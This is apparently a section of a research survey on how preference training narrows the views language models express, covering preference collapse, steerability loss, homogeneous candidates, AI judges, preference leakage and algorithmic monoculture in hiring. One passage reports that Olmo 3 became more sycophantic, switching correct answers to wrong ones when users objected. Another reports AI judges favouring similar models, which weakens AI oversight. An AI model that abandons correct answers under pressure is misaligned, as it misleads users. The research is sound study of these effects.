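A view can also disappear because of the base model, even if β is 1 and the reward model is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that when β is 1, the trained model's odds are the judges' odds multiplied by the base model's. If the judges favour A by 55 to 45 and the base model already gives A 99% of the time, the trained model gives A 99.2% of the time, and the view that 45% of judges hold almost vanishes. If the base model gives A only 1% of the time, the majority's view almost vanishes instead. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training virtually disregards a minority preference.

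They found such lopsided starting points in OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. When they sampled two answers to the same prompt, the model usually gave one a vastly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But they suspect that length is partly responsible. A long answer is less probable than a short one, even if both express the same view, because each additional word multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1. The lopsidedness therefore doesn't show that the models' opinions were equally one-sided.

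Their solution, preference matching, replaces the penalty for leaving the base model with a bonus for variety. Training maximizes the average of

$$r(x, y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The second term is large for answers the model rarely gives, so it discourages concentrating on one answer. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to e^r. With two answers, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so a 55/45 split among judges produces a 55/45 split in the model's answers.

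The method made OPT-1.3B write nonsense when applied directly, because meaningless strings of words vastly outnumber meaningful ones and the reward model hadn't learned to reject them all. Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the bonus to answers to which the base model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest. This reduced the mismatch between each language model's preferences and its reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, where zero would be a perfect match.

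Llama's answers also more than doubled in length, and their entropy, the team's measure of variety, fell from 1.05 to 0.79 despite the closer match to the reward model. Matching also can't recover a disagreement that the reward model has already averaged away.

Slocum and colleagues take a similar approach. The standard penalty both keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour and keeps its answers varied, and they set the strength of each effect separately. In theory, one setting reproduces the judges' proportions exactly, apart from the base model's influence. In their experiments, a compromise between that setting and standard training worked best, because answer quality fell as variety increased. They suggest that noisy labels may partly explain the drop in quality.

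### A narrow default and a lost ability

A model with a narrow default can still serve people who disagree with that default. A cooking assistant might suggest meat when it knows nothing about the user, but switch to vegan recipes on request. It would be a more serious problem for a vegan user if the assistant couldn't write vegan recipes at all. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish default collapse, in which a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from the loss of steerability, which is the model's ability to adopt a stated perspective when instructed to. A model can lose steerability to varying degrees.

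The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and acceptance of hierarchy versus a preference for equal standing. For example, choosing whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open reflects tolerance of uncertainty. They trained on 1,417 questions and kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work and family.

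For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, which made 12 runs per model. They gave Llama-3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma-4 supervised fine-tuning, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning with a reward model on Llama-3.1. At intervals, they measured three things on the held-out questions:

- which side the model chose by default
- whether it followed instructions to answer from each side
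- whether it recognized which answer matched a description of each side

A question counted as steerable or recognized only if the model succeeded for both sides. These are the averages for Llama-3.1, including a repair that the team tried after fine-tuning:

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
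| Follows both sides when instructed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Averaged across runs, the models start out choosing the trained side 50% of the time, because the runs train towards both sides equally often. Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 of at least 1,314 training updates. The effects also spread to questions about work and family, the two subjects missing from training, where the models chose the trained side 99% of the time and were steerable about 1% of the time.

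These figures exaggerate how much ability the models lost, because they come from multiple-choice questions. Dierking and colleagues also asked the models to answer in their own words and had an AI judge rate the answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. The default answers moved from 4.0 to 6.1, towards the trained side, so the default became much narrower here too. But the models could usually still argue for the opposing option, which they had almost never picked in the multiple-choice questions. When the team instructed them to take that side, their answers scored 5.1 towards it, down from 6.3.

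The DPO results show most clearly that a model's default can narrow without much loss of steerability. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every β, but steerability stayed above 80% at a β of 0.5 and fell below 25% at a β of 20. A developer who wants a consistent default therefore has some reason to use no more training pressure than that default requires.

The team used reinforcement learning to test disagreement among judges. When all the labels favoured one side, Llama chose that side by default 52% of the time at a β of 5, 69% at 20 and 90% at 50. The team then created reward models from data in which 75% or 55% of the labels favoured one side. At a β of 1,000, Llama chose the favoured side by default 93% of the time with the 75/25 data, about the same as with unanimous data (92%), and 70% of the time with the 55/45 data.

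The 55/45 result is much weaker than the calculation at the start of this section predicts, for two reasons. The fitted difference in score was about 0.01 at most, not 0.20, probably because each reward model trained for only six or seven steps. The team also varied the labels between questions instead of collecting conflicting labels on the same question, so the reward models had to work out a general preference from inconsistent examples. The models trained on 55/45 data scored the majority's side higher on only about two thirds of the held-out questions, which is close to the 70% default.

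A majority can also gain influence when the reward model is trained. The reward models trained on the 75/25 data favoured the majority's side on about 97% of their own training questions, including most of those labelled in the minority's favour. The minority's view had largely disappeared before preference optimization began.

The figures for reinforcement learning are less reliable than the others. On average, the trained models gave at most 41% of the probability to the letters A and B, so the choice between them reflects only part of what the models might have written. In free text, steerability declined with longer training, and a larger β didn't make it worse.

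### Why models stop following the other side

A model might fail to take the opposing view because it refuses to, or because it can no longer identify which answer expresses that view. In the main experiment, most steering failures occurred on questions where the model had also failed to identify the right answer for each side. Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models only to match answers with descriptions of each side. This restored steerability while mostly preserving the default (last column of the table).

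The repair was uneven. In the run that had trained a short-term outlook, the default fell to 35%, and another model gave valid free-text answers only 21% of the time. The recognition and steering prompts are also worded similarly, so part of the gain may come from practice on a similar task.

A smaller experiment casts doubt on the link between recognition and steerability. The team trained Llama on survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats from very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% even though recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so losing the ability to recognize a view can't be the only reason models stop expressing it. Recognition training also raised steerability here, to 66%.

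None of these experiments describes a deployed model. Dierking and colleagues trained on one dimension at a time, and in most runs every example pushed the same way, so that they could attribute any loss to that pressure. Commercial post-training combines many goals. It also teaches models to follow instructions, which may protect steerability, and popular preference datasets contain much less contrast between values. Dierking and colleagues cite earlier research in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base versions, but that comparison can't show whether one-sided feedback was the cause.

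### Choosing the mix of views

A developer could weaken the training pressure to prevent default collapse, but that would also weaken its benefits. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer choose a target, such as an even split between two perspectives, and penalize the model for departing from it. The ideal result is a compromise between the target and ordinary training:

$$p^*(s) \;\propto\; p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\beta}{\beta + \eta}$$

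Here s is a perspective, p(s) is how often ordinary training would produce it, and q(s) is the target. A smaller η (eta) means a stronger pull towards the target. In the earlier example, where β was 20, ordinary training produced A 98% of the time. With an even target, setting η to 20 reduces that to 88%, and setting it to 1 reduces it to 55%. Within each perspective, the model still favours the highest-scoring answers. A perspective in the target never disappears entirely, however large β becomes, but a large difference in score can still make it rare.

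The practical version is called stance-distribution matching. One AI judge identifies which prompts involve the chosen dimension, and another rates the model's answers to those prompts from 1 to 7. Training then moves the distribution of ratings towards the target. In two trial runs on a version of Llama 3 8B, the team rewarded one side of one dimension while setting a two-sided target for another.

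| Rewarded side | Default on the rewarded side | Dimension with a target | Mismatch with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive achievement | 43% to 97% | Acceptance of hierarchy | 0.58 to 0.24 |
| Indulgence | 82% to 91% | Individualism | 1.12 to 0.67 |

Both runs moved closer to the target, and the reward still worked. The match on individualism improved mainly because neutral answers, which the target did not allow, fell from 24% to 14%. Many of the individualism questions also involved indulgence, so the reward and the target partly conflicted.

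The practical version matches the mix across all relevant prompts, not for each prompt. A model could meet an even target by always favouring individualism on schooling and always favouring collectivism on money, so everyone who asked about schooling would get the same view. The team also has not yet tested whether models trained this way remain steerable.

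## Feedback collected from similar answers and similar judges

Feedback can lose variety before any judge makes a choice. Judges choose among the candidate answers a developer shows them, and if none of those answers expresses a particular value, the data can't show that some judges would have preferred one that did. A developer could therefore recruit judges of every nationality and religion and still collect comparisons that don't reflect their differences.

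*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies almost always offers secular comfort, raters can usually only pick the secular wording they like best.

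### What people chose and what models wrote

To compare people with models, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, using nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their analysis used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, openness to social change), and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (autonomy, tolerance, a say in decisions).

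The survey used 60 everyday requests, such as for a funny wedding toast or advice on electronics for a five-year-old niece. Each participant saw 20 and picked one of four answers to each. Three of the answers covered the two ends of a dimension, either traditional to secular-rational or survival to self-expression, and a balanced position. The researchers selected and labelled these three by hand, but Llama-3.3-70B had written them, so even the contrasting options came from one model. The fourth was Llama's default answer. A traditional or survival choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1, and a person's score on each dimension was the average of their choices.

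In all five countries, people's scores spread widely around the middle in much the same way. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely, 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced one. On average, nearly every model's English answers leaned both secular-rational and self-expressive.

The study's main result is that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. Zhang and colleagues calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and counting the people who scored at least that high on both. The 41% is therefore the share of people who fall in the models' region of the map, not the share of answers that users would like.

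The 41% figure is less precise than it looks because the survey's main analysis left out every choice of Llama's default answer. The default usually leaned secular or self-expressive, so including it would have given that side an extra option. But Americans chose the default 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Including those choices shifts people's scores towards self-expression, which would probably raise the 41%.

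Leaving out the times people chose the default also makes the individual scores noisy. On average, 14 of a participant's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions. If Americans chose the default as often on these as on the others, fewer than six choices remained, or under three per dimension. Someone with no leaning could easily score far from the middle on so few choices, so some of the apparent variety among people is due to chance. Each model's score, by contrast, averaged all the relevant requests. The survey is better evidence that models share a default than that 59% of people dislike it.

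The default also depends on language. Models were a little more varied in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but about saving time and removing economic barriers in Hindi.

### Candidates that differ on purpose

Developers usually generate candidates by sampling several answers independently. In sets of four produced this way, at least one answer was traditional only 15% of the time, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time, averaged over the models. A short calculation shows why drawing more answers is a poor remedy. If each answer has a probability p of being traditional, then

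$$P(\text{at least one in } n) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each answer has a 4% chance of expressing a particular value, a set of four has a 15% chance of including it. Reaching 60% would take 23 answers, and more if the 4% is an average driven by a few unusual requests. More random word choice didn't reliably help, since the wording of an answer can change while its values stay the same. Drawing answers from many models adds little if each model has roughly the same 4% chance.

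Zhang and colleagues instead used what they call negatively correlated sampling, in which a single model is asked to write four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so a secular answer makes another secular answer less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

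They then tested whether models could learn a value from such candidates. The prompts came from PRISM, an earlier dataset about values and controversial topics, whose original answers came from 21 models (an older group than the 21 in the survey). For each target value, GPT-4o picked the candidate that expressed it best, and the team trained Llama models on those choices using supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The table shows how often the same GPT-4o judge rated the trained 8-billion-parameter model as expressing the value better than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

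| Target value | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

GPT-4o was an unusually consistent rater here because it applied one value to every comparison. Its ratings of ordinary candidate responses could still hardly teach traditional values, so the candidates must have been the obstacle. Sampling one model with negative correlation worked better than sampling 21 models independently because the 21 models gave much the same default response, while the single model, when told to vary its values, could express views that rarely appeared in its ordinary responses. Negatively correlated sampling gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, model and training method. The exception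 was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt.

GPT-4o's labels matched human ones on 86% of test comparisons for the first dimension and 78% for the second. Since GPT-4o both chose the training answers and graded the results, its errors matter little to whether a preference can be learned, but more to whether the trained models became traditional in a sense that traditional people would recognize. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their positive result is weaker than their negative one. The failure of ordinary candidates on two such broad dimensions is enough to show a problem, but success on the same two doesn't show that the method recovers other values. Answers that a model generates to reflect "diverse values" may still leave some values out.

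The team used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so the data can show disagreement that InstructGPT's mostly single-judge comparisons could not. Annotators had instructions to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

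However, one model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote all the candidate answers in the dataset. The annotators also needed some English and were mostly well educated, and 69% of those in India were men. The team therefore also released a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

### From GPT-4's grades to a rule without a judge

The judgments can be as uniform as the answers, especially when a single AI model makes them all. *UltraFeedback*, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), an influential early example, collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The researchers mixed models to keep any one style from always marking the better answer. But GPT-4 alone graded all 255,864 answers, from 1 to 5, on four standards the researchers had chosen: following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They also deliberately added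 no conversations about safety.

Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three student annotators on 400 pairs, allowing ties. GPT-4 agreed with individual students about 60% of the time, slightly more than the students agreed with each other (55% to 58%), and with the students' majority 69% of the time. That is a good result for a judge meant to represent typical opinion, but it's less reassuring for anyone who wants the minority's opinion, because GPT-4 gives a single verdict on pairs where the three students might have disagreed.

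Claude 3 Sonnet also judged 266 of these pairs. The table shows how often each judge preferred the answer from a model that Cui and colleagues had trained on GPT-4's feedback.

| Test set | Majority of students | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 79% | 84% | 95% |
| Evol-Instruct | 68% | 57% | 60% |
| UltraChat | 46% | 61% | 74% |

The two AI judges came from rival companies, but on every set they differed from the students in the same direction. This could be partly chance with so few pairs, but it suggests a second AI judge may not correct the first one's errors.

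GPT-4's grades spread to other models when developers trained on UltraFeedback or copied its procedure. *Zephyr* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained on the dataset with DPO and beat a Llama model ten times its size on a chat benchmark. For *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, GPT-4o graded answers from a pool of models on the same four qualities.

Grading the Tülu 3 data cost about $10,000, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposed a method without a judge. One small model writes every preferred answer, and an even smaller model writes every rejected one. The first model's answers are better on average, and the trained model learns from the difference.

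*Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model family that uses this method. Because its recipe is published, Olmo 3 is one of the few recent models whose AI teachers outsiders can trace. The training data for its 7-billion-parameter chat model included about 125,000 pairs that each matched an answer from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 open models. A further 10,000 pairs were longer conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures.

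### Traits that no single pair reveals

Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 learned from its teacher models to abandon correct answers more often when users objected, although the training data didn't visibly contain this behaviour. They asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then had the user object, for example by insisting that the answer was wrong. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference optimization and 32% of the time afterwards. Only 11 of about 260,000 training examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in.

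The trained model's tendency to give in to objections probably came from the difference between the two Qwen models, since the larger one gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller. A model trained only on their pairs gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 models trained on different pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between the teachers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples hardly helped. So a model can learn a value from differences between preferred and rejected answers that are too small to notice in any single pair, if they point the same way throughout the dataset.

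Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how such a signal arises. Suppose a feature, such as bullet points, appears in a share p_c of the larger model's answers and p_r of the smaller model's. Someone who sees only this feature, and guesses when both answers or neither have it, can identify the preferred answer with accuracy

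$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

If the larger model's answer is always preferred, and it uses bullet points 80% of the time while the smaller model uses them 30% of the time, guessing the preferred answer from bullet points alone is 75% accurate, regardless of the answers' quality. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce that accuracy. With many pairs of models, the preferred answers use more bullet points in some pairs and fewer in others, so the average gap shrinks.

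In their experiments, a small Olmo model gained an average of 4.8 points across four tests when it trained on answers from many models ranked by an AI judge, but lost 0.1 points when it trained on fixed pairs. Adding more models without a judge gave part of the benefit for most of the models they trained. Blank and colleagues' results also support using varied teachers, since training only on the pairs GPT-4.1 chose from 23 models raised sycophancy less than half as much as training on the full dataset.

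Curci and colleagues point out that a larger pool of models can't remove a feature that strong models share. If capable models usually write longer answers, length will keep predicting the preferred answer. The same should apply to values. If every strong model in the pool leaned towards self-expression and the weak ones didn't, adding more strong models wouldn't remove that lean.

### Judges that favour similar models

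A developer might try to avoid a judge's bias towards its own answers by choosing a judge from another company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is enough. They measured two models' similarity by how much more often the models gave the same answers, including the same wrong ones, than independent models of equal accuracy would. Nine judges marked 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Multiple-choice versions of the same questions provided the similarity scores and the models' true accuracy.

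Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, since capable models resemble capable judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and tended to be weaker for the largest judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B as right 67% of the time, although Llama was ten percentage points more accurate.

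A plausible explanation is that a judge without an answer key relies on its own beliefs, so it marks a mistake it shares as correct. Goel and colleagues showed a correlation but did not establish its cause. They studied factual questions and did not test whether AI judges also favour models that share their values. The same explanation could apply there, because contested moral questions have no answer key either.

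Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied a more direct connection, in which the judge is related to the model that wrote the training data. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the same three large models judge contests between these "students". The leakage score for two judges is the average of two terms, one for each student:

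$$\frac{W_{\text{own}} - \overline{W}}{\overline{W}}$$

Here W_own is the student's win rate when its own teacher judges, and W̄ is its average win rate across the two judges. A student that wins 62% of contests under its own teacher and 38% under the other has a score of 24%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score near zero could mean that neither judge favoured its own student, but two judges with the same preferences would also score zero, because the formula measures only the difference between them.

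Further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini students varied the relationship and the training method:

| Relation of the judge to the source of the training data | Training | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Fine-tuning on its answers | 23.6% |
| Ancestor of the model that wrote the answers | Fine-tuning on answers | 19% to 22% |
| Same series | Fine-tuning on answers | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | Fine-tuning on answers | 2.8% |
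| Same model | DPO on its preferences between answers | 5.2% |

The last row matters most for AI feedback because the judge there only chose between answers and wrote none. A judge's choices alone passed on much less of its taste than its writing did. Much of the leakage was also superficial. In a rerun with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the students' answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. But leakage was greater on subjective questions than on mathematical ones, and questions about contested values are subjective.

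### The loop from one model to the next

These results suggest a loop in which a model writes candidate answers, a judge picks among them, a new model is trained on those choices, and the new model writes or judges the next candidates. The evidence is much better for some steps than for others.

| Link | Status |
|---|---|
| Models write candidates with similar values | Measured on two dimensions, mainly in English |
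| Similar candidates keep a preference out of the trained model | Measured, with an AI judge in place of human raters |
| AI judges favour answers from similar or related models | Measured for facts and general quality; inferred for values |
| Teachers' leanings enter the next model | Measured for sycophancy |
| A judge's leanings enter the next model through its choices alone | Measured for overall preference, with a small effect; inferred for values |
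| Each round leaves less variety for the next | Inferred |

The last link doesn't follow automatically from the others. If all four candidates are secular, comparing them doesn't make a model more secular, and Bhatia and colleagues found that pairs without a contrast in values hardly change a model's values. A lack of traditional candidates would therefore tend to leave the default where it is. A judge or teacher would have to favour one side consistently to narrow it further. If such a judge halved the share of traditional answers from 4% to 2%, the chance of finding at least one among four candidates would fall from 15% to 8%, and a later judge with different tastes would have fewer chances to reverse the change.

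OpenAI's goblins are a partial precedent, since a model's own answers probably carried a rewarded habit into later training. But companies often interrupt this process by changing teachers, adding human feedback and writing new prompts. The official Tülu 3 model also became slightly less sycophantic during its preference training. A direct test would train several generations of models, each on candidate answers and judgments from the one before, and measure the range of values at every step. A parallel series with the same judge but a fixed set of human-written candidates would show how much of any narrowing came from the candidates.

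## Algorithmic monoculture and its risks

Companies that train on similar candidate answers and similar judges may produce models that make the same judgments. Most of the theory about algorithmic monoculture concerns hiring, where it is easy to see who is harmed by a shared mistake. Some of its results also apply to values, but others depend on features of hiring that a conversation with a chatbot lacks.

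### A more accurate algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

A shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces, as Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order. Each firm hires the highest candidate on its ranking who is still available. It ranks candidates using either its own human evaluator, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives the same ranking to every firm that uses it.

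In an invented example, three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A ranking is either correct or puts the best candidate last, with the other two in the right order. Evaluators rank correctly 60% of the time and the algorithm 80%. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses an evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses an evaluator | 5.2 | 4.8 |
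| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.4 | 5.0 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 5.0 instead of the 5.2 it would have had if both had kept their evaluators. They lose out because two independent evaluators both miss the star only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), but the shared algorithm misses her 20% of the time, and then neither firm hires her. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey slower.

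With these numbers, the trap exists only if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 77% and 84%. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with an evaluator, and above it, sharing the algorithm is better for both firms.

The general theorem needs two main conditions. One is a preference for the first position:

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_1 - \pi_2 \mid \pi_1 \neq \sigma_1] > 0$$

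Here π and σ are independent rankings of equal accuracy, π₁ and π₂ are the values of the first and second candidates in π, σ₁ is the value of the first candidate in σ, and E means the average. The condition is that when the two rankings differ on who is best, the first choice in π is still worth more on average than the second. A firm that hires second then does better with an independent ranking than with a copy of its rival's. The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, is that a firm that hires second gets a better candidate on average if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. The example meets both conditions.

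If both conditions hold, and accuracy can vary smoothly up to perfection, then for any accuracy of the evaluators there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though they would hire better people if both used evaluators. The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. If a firm's rival uses this algorithm, the firm prefers an evaluator, because an independent ranking leads to better hires than a copy of its rival's. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer to use it too. At some accuracy in between, the firm is indifferent, so two firms that share the algorithm each hire exactly as well as a firm with an evaluator does against a rival with the algorithm. But a firm with an evaluator would hire better people if its rival also used one, because the rival would then be weaker competition. Both firms would therefore do better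 with evaluators, and this remains true when the algorithm is made slightly more accurate, so that each firm strictly prefers it.

The conditions hold in some standard models of ranking and fail in others. They always hold in the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. They can fail when there are 15 candidates and the noise produces more extreme errors than a normal distribution would. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula from pairs to whole rankings, sharing makes no difference.

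The losses in worked examples are mostly small. With three firms, Kleinberg and Raghavan found that average value fell from 0.552 to 0.551, and in a case with two firms and three candidates the loss was about 4%. They also constructed cases in which the total value of the hires turned negative, because a worker can cost more than they produce. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning that testing an algorithm on its own can't show how well its many users will do collectively.

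### Rejected everywhere

The theorem concerns losses to employers. For applicants, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, defined outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it as a ratio:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

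Each f is the share of people that one system fails, so the denominator is how often all k systems would fail the same person if their failures were independent. An H of 1 means that they fail the same person exactly that often.

Suppose three employers each reject 20% of applicants, and everyone applies to all three.

| Screening systems | Rejected by all three | H |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | 1 |
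| Partly similar | 4% | 5 |
| One shared system | 20% | 25 |

Each employer rejects the same number of people in every row, so an audit of one employer at a time would find no difference between the rows. The ratio H can also mislead on its own. If the three employers shared a system that rejected half of all applicants, H would be only 4, although far more people would be rejected by all three. An H above 1 doesn't prove that the systems share anything either, because careful employers working independently would all reject an applicant for a lawyer's job who hadn't passed the bar exam.

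To test whether sharing raises H, Bommasani and colleagues trained simple models on public records, including US census data, to predict outcomes such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. The models for different tasks either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Sharing records usually made the failures (wrong predictions) more homogeneous, while the models' error rates stayed almost identical. The census results also showed more homogenization for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could overlook people whom every system fails.

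Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended partly on how developers adapted it. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models built on CLIP, a large model of images and text, contrary to the team's prediction. Among the models built on CLIP, those that kept it unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top were more homogeneous than those that adjusted all its weights. Language models followed the same pattern, though these tests could compare only groups, not individuals.

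In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. On average, its algorithms advised against 42% of applications. They advised against every application from 10% of the people who applied to four positions, and from 4% of those who applied to ten. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate, those shares would be about 3% and 0.02%. People who applied widely may have picked stricter positions, but the observed shares were also significantly higher than a baseline that used each position's own rejection rate.

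The team contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, and rejections followed the pattern expected from independent decisions. The comparison is weak because the experimenters had designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so any competent screening would produce some shared rejections. Pymetrics also reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor session could count against them at many firms even if the algorithms differed.

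When the researchers had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But applicants would have needed to submit about 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected every time to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

### Arbitrary exclusion and the number of jobs

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that arbitrariness is not normally a moral concern but becomes one when the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, judges a person in many places. If one manager interviews only people with purple shoelaces, the people he turns away can apply elsewhere, but a meaningless quirk repeated across many systems can exclude a person from many opportunities. On this view, people can have a complaint even if the quirk is unrelated to race, sex or any other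 recognized group. Creel has since argued that people shut out in this way could reasonably object if a cheap alternative existed, and she favours adding some randomness to each firm's screening.

A fixed number of jobs complicates this argument. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023), Peng and Garg model a market in which firms fill all their positions and there are more applicants than positions. An applicant has a true value v, and firms see only that value plus random noise. The applicant gets at least one offer if

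$$\text{shared algorithm: } v + X > c_s \qquad \text{independent: } v + \max(X_1, \ldots, X_m) > c_i$$

where X is the noise in the shared score, X₁ to X_m are the separate errors of m firms, and c is the score a firm requires. Independent evaluations give applicants more chances of a lucky score, so the required score has to be higher to fill the same number of jobs. If 1,000 people apply for 500 jobs, 500 go without under either system.

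A shared algorithm changes who gets which job. Anyone who scores high enough for one firm scores high enough for all of them and can take their favourite job, so applicants on average do better. Firms do worse, because one unlucky score can exclude an excellent applicant from the whole market. With many independent firms, an excellent applicant will almost certainly impress at least one, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. People who can send many applications have an advantage under independent evaluation but not under a shared algorithm.

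Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that exclusion is no reason to prefer many algorithms to one. They note that independent rankings can exclude people too, since an applicant whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm hires a different favourite. Their argument is compatible with the pymetrics data, which record who passed a first screening, not who eventually found work. But it means that a high rate of shared rejection can't by itself show that monoculture leaves more people unemployed.

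They accept that many independent algorithms can bring in more information than one, but argue that a single algorithm could combine all that information. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, independent firms hired better people than firms that shared one ordinary ranking, but firms that shared the average of all the independent estimates did best. It is less clear whether anyone could build such a combined system, since it would require every firm's private information.

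### From hiring to values

Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem assumes that candidates have a true order, so that one ranking can be more accurate than another. Answers to whether someone should put their career before their parents' wishes may have no such order. The theorem doesn't directly apply to questions with no correct answer, and neither does its central idea that independent judges catch each other's mistakes. Even if moral truths exist, nobody can score models against them as an employer can score hires.

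Averaging people's preferences also works differently from averaging estimates of a worker's ability. The estimates all concern the same quantity, so averaging them cancels errors. When one grieving person wants a religious reply and another wants a secular one, neither preference is an error, and a compromise might suit neither person.

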